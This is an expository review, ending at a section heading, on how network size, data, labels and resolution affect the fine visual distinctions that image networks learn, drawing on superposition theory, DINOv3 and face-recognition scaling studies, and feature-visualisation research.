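With a hidden layer, the network separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon. Until it separates those two, its value for "the salmon can fly" wrongly rises, first to ¼, the average over all four items, and then to ½, the average over the two animals. The value then falls to 0.

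The strengths that determine how long each pattern takes to learn also determine which patterns a small network leaves out. A linear network with m hidden units can keep at most m patterns, and it does best by keeping the m strongest. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) starts from this classical result. In the example, each hidden unit has four incoming and seven outgoing weights. A network with two hidden units, and so 22 weights, can distinguish animals from plants but never a canary from a salmon, however long it trains. Four hidden units, with 44 weights, are enough for every distinction in the table. Forty units would add nothing, because the data contain no further distinctions.

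Whether a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones depends partly on the data. Saxe and colleagues proved that it does so when properties are passed down a family tree with occasional changes, because broader branches then have larger singular values. They also constructed data in which a middle level, such as birds, has the strongest pattern and is learned first. Their calculation assumes small initial weights, small training steps and inputs that are unrelated to one another. The last assumption fails for photographs, since a picture of a canary is more like a picture of a finch than one of an oak.

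A category can also be too weak for a network of any size to find. Suppose that K₀ of N₀ items belong to a category, and that each of its K_f properties, out of N_f in total, occurs with probability p in members and q elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f)

and show that the network learns nothing about the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items with 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 items the coherence is 0.95 and it can't. The number of hidden units doesn't appear in the formula, so extra parameters would not help.

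Evidence from image networks is indirect. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) examined the mistakes of several networks trained on ImageNet. More than 98% of them confused one natural object with another or one man-made object with another, whereas random mistakes would mix the two groups about half the time if the groups were equally large. The networks had learned the broad distinction better than the fine ones, but their final errors don't show which they learned first. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, and concluded that deep networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise individual examples. That fits the theory too, although a simple pattern is not necessarily a broad category.

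### Rare skills need more room

A network may also miss a distinction because it seldom matters. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to explain why the error of large networks often falls as a power of their size, which means that every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the error by the same factor. Their model makes three assumptions:

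1. What a network has to learn consists of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and it either has a piece or lacks it.
2. Some skills reduce the error more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which skills are needed follows a power law. The kth most common skill is needed in a share of cases pₖ = k^−(α+1) / Z, where Z makes the shares add up to 1.

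If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about n = N/C skills. The share of cases that require a skill it lacks is then roughly proportional to n^−α.

If α = 1, frequency falls as 1/k² and Z = π²/6 ≈ 1.645. The most common skill covers 61% of cases and the next covers 15%. The sum of 1/k² over all skills beyond the nth is close to 1/n, so a network with the 100 most common skills misses 0.01/1.645, or about 0.6% of cases. A network with the 1,000 most common skills misses about 0.06%. If each skill takes 10,000 parameters, the first network needs 1 million parameters and the second needs 10 million.

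The larger network also needs far more data. The hundredth skill comes up once in about 16,400 examples and the thousandth once in about 1.64 million. If learning a skill takes ten examples, the smaller network needs about 164,000 training examples and the larger one 16.4 million. Learning ten times as many skills therefore takes ten times the parameters but a hundred times the data. Without more training pictures, extra parameters soon stop helping.

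Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each input had a marker for one task and 100 other bits, and the network had to decide whether the three bits assigned to that task contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks had one hidden layer of between 10 and 500 neurons. Wider networks learned more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. Performance on a given task jumped at a certain width, but the average over all tasks improved smoothly.

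Text models only partly fit this description. In the Pythia series of language models, the average loss fell by about 17% for each tenfold increase in parameters (α = 0.083), far more slowly than in the 1/k² example. The loss on some words dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most words takes many skills at once. They also acknowledge that a smooth process could be a simpler explanation, and say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

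They then looked for skills inside the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 of its correct predictions according to which weights each would change in training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this only weakly supports the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how loss depends on the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

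In the quantisation model, skills are independent, whereas visual features build on one another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) analyses artificial hierarchical data similar to the random hierarchy model described earlier, but with some replacement rules far more common than others. In classification, the error falls as a power of the number of examples. The exponent depends on how unevenly the rules are distributed, and the hierarchy adds a large constant factor. Rare variants of a feature can therefore keep causing errors until the training set is large, even if the class itself is common. When the task is to predict the next symbol in a sequence, the distribution of rules affects only the details of the curve, so results from text models may not carry over to image classifiers. The theory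 describes the effect of more data and doesn't cover the effect of more parameters.

### Some rare cases have to be memorised

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that learning rare cases also requires memorisation. Suppose a class consists of many subtypes, some of which appear only once in the training set. If such a subtype looks unlike the others, the network can recognise it later only by memorising the label of that one example. The network has no reliable way to distinguish a mislabelled picture from a rare subtype, because both look like one-offs in the data, so it has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy.

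Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on images. They defined the memorisation of a training image as

(probability of the right label after training with the image) − (probability after training without it)

Feldman and Zhang scored each ImageNet image by how much training on it improved a network's chance of labelling it correctly. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. About 1,400 networks had therefore trained on any given image and 600 had not. An image that the first group labels correctly 95% of the time and the second 20% scores 0.75.

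About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3 for memorisation. Removing them reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. This is surprising because the memorised images include outliers and labelling errors. The theory also implies that single training images should matter for particular test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the total, for which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had such an effect. In most cases the two images looked alike.

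This is good evidence that networks store rare visual cases and benefit from doing so, but it concerns the data rather than the number of parameters. Size matters if a network's storage is limited. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the total amount text models memorised levelled off near their capacity, and that with more data they memorised less about each example. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorised examples may also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, cites support for Feldman's theory from both images and text, but says it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions hold for typical datasets.

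Pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network, gives more direct evidence of how size affects a network's handling of images. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that networks with very different numbers of weights could have similar overall accuracy but behave quite differently on a small subset of images. Average accuracy can therefore hide much of what extra parameters contribute. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that, as weights were removed from networks for medical images, performance generally fell earlier and further on rarer diseases than on common ones. It suggests that networks develop redundant features for common diseases but rely on fewer connections for rare ones.

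These results are consistent with the idea that rare cases depend on spare capacity. However, a network trained at a small size might use its weights differently from a large network that has had weights removed.

### Wider layers reduce interference

Superposition lets a network keep rare features by storing them as overlapping directions, but the overlap causes errors. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small model that compresses a list of n feature strengths into m hidden numbers and tries to recover the list from them. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the hidden layer. If only feature j is active, the output for feature i receives a contribution proportional to the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ, which adds about (wᵢ·wⱼ)² to the loss.

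More dimensions leave more room to keep the directions apart. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

κ = √[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

which is close to √(1/m) when n is much larger than m. Squared overlaps therefore fall as 1/m, and so does the loss:

loss ∝ 1/m

Suppose a layer stores 10,000 features. The smallest possible value of κ² is 0.0099 with 100 units and 0.0009 with 1,000 units. If 50 features of strength 1 are active at once and their contributions add up like random noise, the typical error is √(50 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.70 in the narrow layer and √(50 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.21 in the wide one. If two birds differ by 0.5 in the strength of a feature for yellow bills, the noise in the narrow layer would often hide the difference. A negative bias followed by ReLU can remove some of this noise.

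Liu and colleagues found that the 1/m rule held for quite different distributions of feature frequency, as long as all features were represented and the frequencies were not too uneven. They also compared the rule with four series of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each word or word fragment as a feature. The average squared overlap in the final layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the size-dependent part of the loss fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). In an earlier series of text models, the parameter count grew as about m^2.5, so halving the interference by making a model wider would take nearly six times as many parameters.

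The match in exponents is suggestive, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that measurements of the final layer don't show why the whole network's loss falls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that wider language models usually have more layers too. The exponent also varies between toy models. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) obtained an exponent of 1.30 in a similar set-up with 32 to 512 hidden dimensions.

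The evidence for images comes from small classifiers. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) found that designs that rely on interference scale poorly when parameters are few, and that reducing interference improved scaling. This supports the idea that overlap harms small image networks, but changing a network's design is not the same as changing its size. The toy models also treat features as independent, so they have no pairs that are especially alike, as two species of gull would be. They show why a wider layer could preserve small differences in general, but they don't model the task of telling similar things apart.

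### Rarity and interference in one model

A network can gain from size in both ways, by representing more features and by representing them with less noise. Guo and colleagues studied when each happens in the same kind of toy model. Leaving a feature out causes an error that doesn't depend on width. Including it causes interference, which shrinks as the layer gets wider, so below a certain width it pays to drop some features. The width at which all of them fit grows as

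m* ∝ E × ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E the average number active at once. With 10,000 features and 50 active, the expression on the right is 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265, which gives the order of magnitude.

Below a width of m*, most of the loss comes from missing features, and extra width mainly lets the network represent more features, starting with the most common. Above m*, every feature has a direction, and extra width mainly reduces interference between features. m* is larger when some features are much rarer than others. Guo and colleagues obtained these results only on artificial data, so it is an open question whether real image networks are wider or narrower than m*.

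### Where the explanations disagree

The table compares the explanations and the data on which researchers have tested them.

| Explanation | What extra parameters provide | Evidence from images | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | Room for weaker patterns, until every pattern in the data has a place | Errors of trained networks | Exact solution for linear networks |
| Rare skills | Room for less common skills | Pruning, indirectly | Artificial tasks and text models |
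| Memorised cases | Storage for one-off examples | Retraining without particular images, and pruning | Theory and text models |
| Less interference | Less noise in every feature | Comparison of small classifiers | Toy models and text models |

The predictions differ for birds that are common but look alike, such as herring gulls and lesser black-backed gulls, and for a bird that is rare in photographs but unmistakable, such as the shoebill. If rarity is what matters, a larger network should improve mainly on the shoebill, perhaps suddenly. If interference matters, it should improve gradually on all three, even though it has seen the gulls thousands of times. The theory of linear networks predicts that a network will be slow to tell the gulls apart because few properties separate them, and that longer training could help even if the network stays the same size.

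The predicted rates of improvement also differ. Suppose feature frequencies fall as 1/k^1.2. If a toy network with a layer of width m keeps only the m most common features, its loss falls as m^−0.2, so a layer ten times as wide still has 63% of the loss. If it stores all the features with overlap, the loss falls as 1/m, and 10% remains. Text models look more like the second case. The image studies described here don't settle the matter, because none compares networks of different widths on cases that vary separately in rarity and similarity.

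### A finer distinction need not have its own unit

None of these explanations implies that a larger network has a unit for herring gulls. In the linear network, training determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, starting each from different small random weights. The similarities between items were nearly identical in the two networks, but the individual units responded differently.

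The canary and the salmon show how this can happen. Suppose one hidden unit carries the animal-or-plant pattern and another the canary-or-salmon pattern. After training, the canary produces responses of 0.66 and 0.71 in these units, and the salmon 0.66 and −0.71. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate, the canary's responses become 0.97 and −0.04, and the salmon's −0.04 and 0.97. The output is the same, but the network now seems to have a canary unit and a salmon unit. At most other angles, both units respond to a mixture. A nonlinear function after the hidden layer would restrict such rotations, so individual units may matter more in real image networks, but the theory of learning order gives no reason to expect one unit per distinction.

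In the quantisation model, a skill uses a number of parameters, which could be spread over many units. Memorised cases may also be spread over many units. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer on different subsets of the images, they could no longer detect memorisation. This suggests that most of it happens in the hidden layers, but their method doesn't locate it in particular units. In the interference account, most features can't have a unit to themselves, because a layer stores more features than it has units, for example 10,000 features in 1,000 units.

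## How much of the fine detail comes from size rather than data, labels or resolution?

A larger network that makes finer distinctions than a smaller one usually differs from it in more than size. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as DINOv2, Meta's previous model, and it is better at recognising species. But Meta also trained it for 1 million steps instead of 625,000, and on more than 1.6 billion pictures instead of 142 million. Larger models often process larger pictures too. We need comparisons in which only one of these factors changes to separate their effects.

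### Species recognition doesn't follow size

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared models on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. They froze each network and trained only a linear layer on its output, using the species labels. The score therefore measures how well the network's features already separate species, but doesn't identify those features.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on | Correct species |
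|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 1.1 billion | Pictures alone | 70.6% |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | Pictures alone | 86.1% |
| PEcore | 1.9 billion | Pictures with captions | 87.0% |
| AIMv2 | 3 billion | Pictures with captions | 83.2% |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | Pictures alone | 89.8% |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | Pictures alone | 74.1% |
| EVA-CLIP | 18 billion | Pictures with captions | 83.5% |

Franca and DINOv2 are the same size, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Web-DINO with DINOv2's method. Web-DINO has more than six times as many parameters as DINOv2 but gets nearly twice as many pictures wrong. The two models differ mainly in their training pictures. Meta chose DINOv2's to resemble those in standard tests, while Fan and colleagues used a less selective collection from the web.

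Siméoni and colleagues tested the effect of data by training the same model for 200,000 steps on different sets of pictures. Trained on an unsorted pool from Instagram, the model identified species with 70.1% accuracy. Grouping the pool into clusters of similar pictures and sampling these evenly, so that common subjects would not dominate, raised accuracy to 81.3%. Selecting pictures that resembled those in existing research datasets gave 86.0%, and combining both selections with some public datasets gave 87.0%. Compared with the unsorted pool, this mixture cut species errors from 29.9% to 13.0%, but ImageNet errors only from 15.2% to 12.8%.

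Part of this gain may come from training on pictures that look like the test pictures. Still, the choice of data mattered far more for the fine distinction than for ImageNet's mostly coarser ones. Le and colleagues found something similar in 2012. Their billion-parameter network lost most of its ability to detect faces when they removed faces from its training pictures.

### Networks of different sizes trained on the same pictures

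Fan and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of size. They trained five vision transformers of different sizes on the same 2 billion pictures, each seen once at 224×224 pixels, with the same training settings. For the reading test, they connected each model to the same language model, which answered questions about charts, documents and text in photographs. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over categories.

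| Parameters | Layers | Width | ImageNet accuracy | Reading score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 | 1,536 | 84.7% | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| 2 billion | 24 | 2,688 | 85.2% | 26.8 | 50.6 |
| 3 billion | 26 | 3,072 | 85.7% | 28.3 | 50.2 |
| 5 billion | 32 | 3,584 | 85.8% | 30.2 | 49.5 |
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 86.0% | 31.4 | 49.1 |

Increasing the parameter count sevenfold reduced the ImageNet error rate by less than a tenth, from 15.3% to 14.0%. Reading, which requires fine distinctions such as telling "c" from "e", improved more. Extra depth can't explain either gain, because the smallest model has the most layers. Segmentation, which depends more on spatial detail, was best at 2 billion parameters and then declined slightly. A single set of training settings may suit some sizes better than others, so small differences between neighbouring rows don't mean much.

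The benefit of size depended on the data and the training task. When Fan and colleagues trained models of 1 to 5 billion parameters on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs instead, the models' average score on all question-answering tests stayed between 46.0 and 46.4. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters on the same 2 billion pictures.

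Changing the training pictures improved reading more than adding parameters did. Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3% of pictures that showed charts, tables or documents, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on them until it had processed 2 billion pictures, counting repeats. Its reading score rose by 13.6 points, from 26.8 to 40.4, while going from 1 to 7 billion parameters added 8.1 points.

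Fan and colleagues did not test their series of models on iNaturalist, but *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) compared model sizes on fine-grained classification. Moving from DINOv2 Base (about 86 million parameters) to Large (300 million) improved average accuracy by only 0.6%, and moving to giant (1.1 billion) added another 0.3%. A 6-billion-parameter model from another series, InternVL, was no better than DINOv2 Large.

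These small gains probably understate what size contributes, because the smaller DINOv2 models learned from the largest one, a procedure called distillation. Some fine-grained tests also leave little room for improvement. On a standard set of flower images, five of the nine models that Siméoni and colleagues compared scored 99.7%.

Distillation changes what a comparison of model sizes can show, because the smaller models learn from a larger one. Siméoni and colleagues kept the full DINOv3 model fixed and trained smaller transformers to reproduce its outputs. ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs of objects, and the landmark test requires a model to find other photographs of the same building.

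| Parameters | ObjectNet accuracy | Landmark score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 50.9% | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| 86 million | 64.1% | 58.5 | 51.8 |
| 300 million | 74.8% | 63.1 | 54.9 |
| 840 million | 78.6% | 64.5 | 54.8 |
| 6.7 billion (teacher) | 79.0% | 60.7 | 55.9 |

The smallest models are clearly too small to hold everything the teacher learned. But increasing the size eightfold from 840 million parameters adds little, and the teacher's landmark score is lower than those of two of its students. The teacher's scores come from separate tables, so small differences may reflect the test settings. Most of the large model's useful features therefore fit into a much smaller network. But the small network learned from the large one, and might not have found the same features by itself.

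### Long training can blur spatial detail

DINOv3's training also produced a clear case in which recognition improved while spatial detail got worse. The network represents a picture as one list of numbers for each patch plus a summary list for the whole picture, and it learns by imitating a teacher whose weights are a running average of its own. It has two main tasks:

1. Given one crop of a photograph, produce a summary that matches the teacher's summary of a different crop.
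2. Given a photograph with some patches hidden, predict the teacher's lists for the missing patches.

The first task rewards features that stay the same wherever the crop falls, while the second rewards features specific to a location. Siméoni and colleagues found that the first task increasingly dominated as training went on. ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation performance began to fall after about 200,000 steps and, in the largest model, eventually dropped below its early level.

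The change is visible in maps of one chosen patch's similarity to every other patch in the picture. After 200,000 steps, the similar patches formed a smooth, compact region. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had become similar to the chosen patch. The patch lists had also moved closer to the summary list, so each patch list described its own location less specifically.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, makes the network keep the pattern of similarities it had earlier in training. They scale every patch's list to length 1 and stack the lists as the rows of a table X. Multiplying X by its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped, gives the Gram matrix, which contains the cosine between every pair of patches. The added loss is

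L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where S is the current network and G an earlier version of the teacher. The double bars mean that the differences between corresponding entries are squared and added up.

Suppose a patch of wing and a patch of sky had a cosine of 0.1 in the earlier version and now have 0.6. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the loss. If the network rotated all its patch lists together, no cosine would change, so the loss would stay the same. The network can therefore keep changing its features as long as it preserves how alike the patches are.

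Siméoni and colleagues applied this loss only after 1 million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. On one test, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6. It reached 55.7 when they ran the earlier version on pictures at twice the resolution and then shrank its patch features to the usual grid. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%. Using a version from step 1 million as the reference gave worse results, because its patches were already inconsistent.

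Fan and colleagues' results show the same trade-off without this remedy. When their 7-billion-parameter model processed 8 billion pictures instead of 2 billion, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.0% to 86.5%, but its segmentation score fell from 49.1 to 42.1. On a segmentation test that also uses earlier layers and larger pictures, the score fell only from 54.7 to 52.6, so some of the detail missing from the last layer may survive elsewhere. In the finished DINOv3 model, features from around layer 32 of 40 were best for estimating depth, tracking objects and matching points between views, whereas classification improved up to the last layer.

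Size may make the problem worse, but it isn't the whole cause. Siméoni and colleagues report it in long training runs of models with more than 300 million parameters. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) studied it in a transformer with about 21 million. The paper attributes the decline partly to a shortcut in training, in which information about the picture's subject spreads to unrelated patches. The usual attention weights are never exactly zero. Replacing them with a rule that can give patches zero weight improved segmentation and preserved recognition accuracy.

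*CODI* (2026) reports a different pattern in a DINOv2 model trained on ImageNet. The model's summary of each image drew mainly on a few distinctive patches, such as a cat's eyes and mouth. Segmentation errors usually fell on other patches, such as the wheels of a bus. A network can recognise a cat from its eyes and mouth, but segmentation requires useful features for every part of the picture.

Gram anchoring may not preserve every kind of detail. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tried a variant that takes its reference similarities from the original DINO model. In a Base transformer, this made it much easier to match the same point in two views, but had mixed effects on how well patch features recorded appearance. In a Large transformer, it improved how well patch features in deep layers recorded appearance, but did not consistently help with matching. *Vision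 Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) argues that the underlying weakness is an objective that rewards agreement rather than spatial structure, and makes spatial structure the training goal.

### Finer labels teach finer features

The specificity of the labels can change what a network learns from the same pictures. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) trained networks on either coarse or fine labels and tested both on the coarse ones. The researchers converted each fine answer to the coarse category it belongs to. On CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet, training with fine labels on 40% of the pictures gave higher accuracy than training with coarse labels on all of them. Since the test was coarse, the fine labels must have helped the networks learn features useful for more than naming subcategories.

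*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) reports a larger experiment on ImageNet-21k, whose labels form a hierarchy. The researchers made coarser versions of the labels by moving up a fixed number of levels. A picture labelled "Siberian husky" might become "sled dog", then "working dog", then "dog". They trained a network on each version and then adapted it to the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet. The original, most specific labels worked best.

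*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) proves that, for data with a suitable hierarchy, a network trained on coarse labels learns only the common features well, while one trained on fine labels also learns rarer ones. Suppose most dogs are recognisable by the shape of their heads. A network that only has to answer "dog" can rely on that shape, but one that must name the breed also needs features for coats and ears. Those features can later help it recognise a dog whose head is hidden in a photograph.

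In experiments on iNaturalist, more specific labels helped only when the label hierarchy was meaningful and the training labels fit the later task. Networks don't always need labels to learn the features, since DINOv3 used none until the final linear layer and still had the highest species accuracy in the comparison above. But when networks do learn from labels, we can't learn much about the effect of size by comparing a small network with a larger one trained on finer labels.

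### Resolution sets a limit that parameters can't remove

A bird's bill that spans 20 pixels in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 4.5 pixels when the photograph is reduced to a width of 224, and to about 10 at a width of 518. A stripe on the bill may disappear in the smaller version, and adding parameters to the model cannot recover it. A transformer with 14-pixel patches divides the smaller version into 256 patches and the larger one into 1,369.

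Fan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for another 20,000 steps at higher resolution. Its reading score rose from 39.4 at 224 pixels to 55.1 at 518 pixels, about twice the gain from increasing the parameters sevenfold. ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 86.5%, so testing on ImageNet alone would not have shown this gain. Presumably most objects in ImageNet are large enough to recognise at 224 pixels.

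Larger pictures help only if the network can use them. Siméoni and colleagues tested two convolutional networks of the same design, each with 198 million parameters, on ObjectNet. When they increased the picture width from 256 to 512 pixels, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 47.7% for the network trained on ImageNet labels, but rose from 59.3% to 65.2% for the one distilled from DINOv3, whose training included larger pictures.

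In *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller, frozen transformer on the same picture at several scales and combined the results. This could outperform a larger model on classification, segmentation and other tasks, and the combined features could closely approximate the larger model's. The larger models still generalised better on hard examples. Part of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from detail that a small network could also use if given the picture at several scales.

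### Face recognition responds to both size and data

Face recognition is a better test of fine distinctions because every category is one person. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2022) trained eight networks on the same 42 million photographs of 2 million people. It then tested them on 1.6 million photographs of 242,000 people, with a threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

| Network | Billion operations per photograph | Same-person pairs missed |
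|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.6 | 20.87% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.3 | 5.97% |
| ResNet-100 | 12.1 | 3.31% |
| ResNet-200 | 23.5 | 2.30% |
| ViT-Tiny | 1.5 | 7.70% |
| ViT-Small | 5.7 | 4.13% |
| ViT-Base | 11.4 | 2.58% |
| ViT-Large | 25.3 | 2.15% |

This is the strongest evidence here that size helps with a fine distinction. All eight networks were trained on the same data with the same method, and those within each family used the same training schedule. Misses fell at every step up in size. The ResNets differ mainly in depth, so depth seems to help too, although each step up from ResNet-50 roughly doubled the computation for a smaller gain.

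With a 50-layer ResNet, misses also fell as the training set grew, from 13.75% with 200,000 people to 8.30% with 600,000 and 6.14% with 2 million. The number of photographs grew in proportion, from 4 million to 12 million and then 42 million. The network went through each set 20 times, so it also trained for longer on the larger ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of more people, more photographs and longer training.

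There is some evidence that adding people to a face dataset has a different effect from adding photographs. *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017) found lower accuracy with a dataset that had about four times as many photographs as another but only a quarter as many people. In a separate test, lowering the minimum number of photographs per person from 100 to 10 gave five times as many people and three times as many photographs, but improved accuracy by only 0.28%. A network apparently needs many people to learn how faces differ, and enough photographs of each person to learn what stays the same from one photograph to the next.

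Other studies that kept the network fixed also found that data matters. In *WebFace260M* (2022), a 100-layer ResNet missed 3.97% of same-person pairs after training on an older dataset and 2.30% after training on the 42 million photographs. In *GIF* (2025), which used the same type of network and a newer training method, misses fell from 2.17% to 1.58% when the dataset grew from 4 million to 42 million photographs. The gains from more data also diminish. *FaceNet* (2015) reported 60% fewer errors when the training set grew from millions of faces to tens of millions, but only a small further gain from hundreds of millions.

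How much size helps also depends on the amount of data. You and colleagues suggest that their Large transformer barely improved on Base because a training set of 360,000 people limited the larger model. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* still found a gain between models of these sizes when training on 2 million people. But better training can matter more than the step from Base to Large. The Large model from You and colleagues missed 1.51% of pairs on the test in the table, compared with 2.15% for the earlier model of the same size trained on the same photographs.

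### What changes when only the network changes

Pruning removes weights but leaves the layers, labels and resolution unchanged. To find which photographs it affects first, Hooker and colleagues trained groups of networks with and without pruning and recorded each group's most common answer for each photograph. If most unpruned networks answer "husky" and most pruned ones answer "malamute", the photograph counts as affected. Affected photographs were more often atypical or noisy, and people also found them harder to classify. The definition includes any change in the most common answer, even when the unpruned networks' answer was wrong.

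In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith varied width and depth and found that wide and deep networks made different patterns of errors across classes, even when their overall accuracy was similar. Adding layers therefore doesn't have the same effect as adding channels, and overall accuracy alone can't show which distinctions each improves.

They also found that when a network was large relative to its training set, many of its layers had very similar activity. These layers mostly preserved and passed on the direction in which their activity varied most. Extra layers in such a network may add few new features, which would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that larger models gained nothing when trained only on ImageNet.

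These accuracy scores are only indirect evidence about hidden features. A larger network might separate two gull species because it detects a new marking, detects a familiar one more reliably, or combines the same features better. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) compared the features directly. Feature visualisations from wide and narrow networks differed dramatically, and the wide networks' hidden layers contained interpretable information that seemed to be missing from narrow networks with the same test accuracy. A linear classifier for a new task also did much better with the wide networks' features. Extra width can therefore improve the hidden features even when accuracy on the original task doesn't change.

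With data, labels and resolution fixed, increasing network size cut missed face matches by a factor of nine across the ResNets and nearly four across the transformers. Larger networks were also better at reading and slightly better at recognising objects when the training pictures were varied enough, but they did not consistently capture spatial detail better. None of these studies counted how many finer features the larger networks had gained.

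## Does the picture show what a unit does with ordinary images?

To count the finer features in a network, researchers need to know what each unit responds to, but activation maximisation shows them only what makes the unit respond most strongly. When a network processes an ordinary photograph, most of its units respond moderately or barely at all, and the network's output depends on those responses too. The picture is a good guide to a unit only if researchers can infer from it how the unit behaves when it responds less strongly.

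### Most of a unit's effect lies below its peak

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest responses. They set the channels of a 50-layer ResNet to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They defined a channel's impact on a photograph as the average of these two changes, each as a share of the network's total. They ranked the photographs by how strongly the channel responded and added up the impact from the top of the list, ignoring whether each change was for better or worse.

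| Photographs with the strongest responses | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last stage | Share of impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 100 photographs account for 1.5% of the impact, compared with 0.2% if every photograph mattered equally. A photograph near the peak therefore matters more than seven times as much as an average one, but over 98% of the impact still comes from the rest. The figures may exaggerate the importance of low responses, because the total includes many tiny changes that have little to do with the feature.

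A unit's weaker responses can also be caused by different things from its strongest ones. One channel in the last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Another responds to birds at all response strengths, but the kind of bird varies with the strength. A picture of what produces the strongest response would leave out the first channel's dog-like animals and some of the second channel's birds.

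In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that optimised pictures usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do. The gap was smaller in a network trained to resist adversarial examples, where some photographs activated units slightly more strongly than the optimised pictures did.

Görgün and colleagues found no such gap for 90 hidden units of an ordinary 50-layer ResNet. They compared optimised pictures of each unit with the 50 photographs that activated it most. On average, a randomly chosen MACO picture activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these photographs only 26% of the time. The figure was 31% for the older method without fixed magnitudes. The regularisers probably explain much of the disagreement, since Fel and colleagues had more than doubled a unit's response just by leaving out the random cropping and noise.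 A picture that activates a unit less than its top 50 photographs do may still activate it far more than usual.

### Comparing pictures and photographs layer by layer

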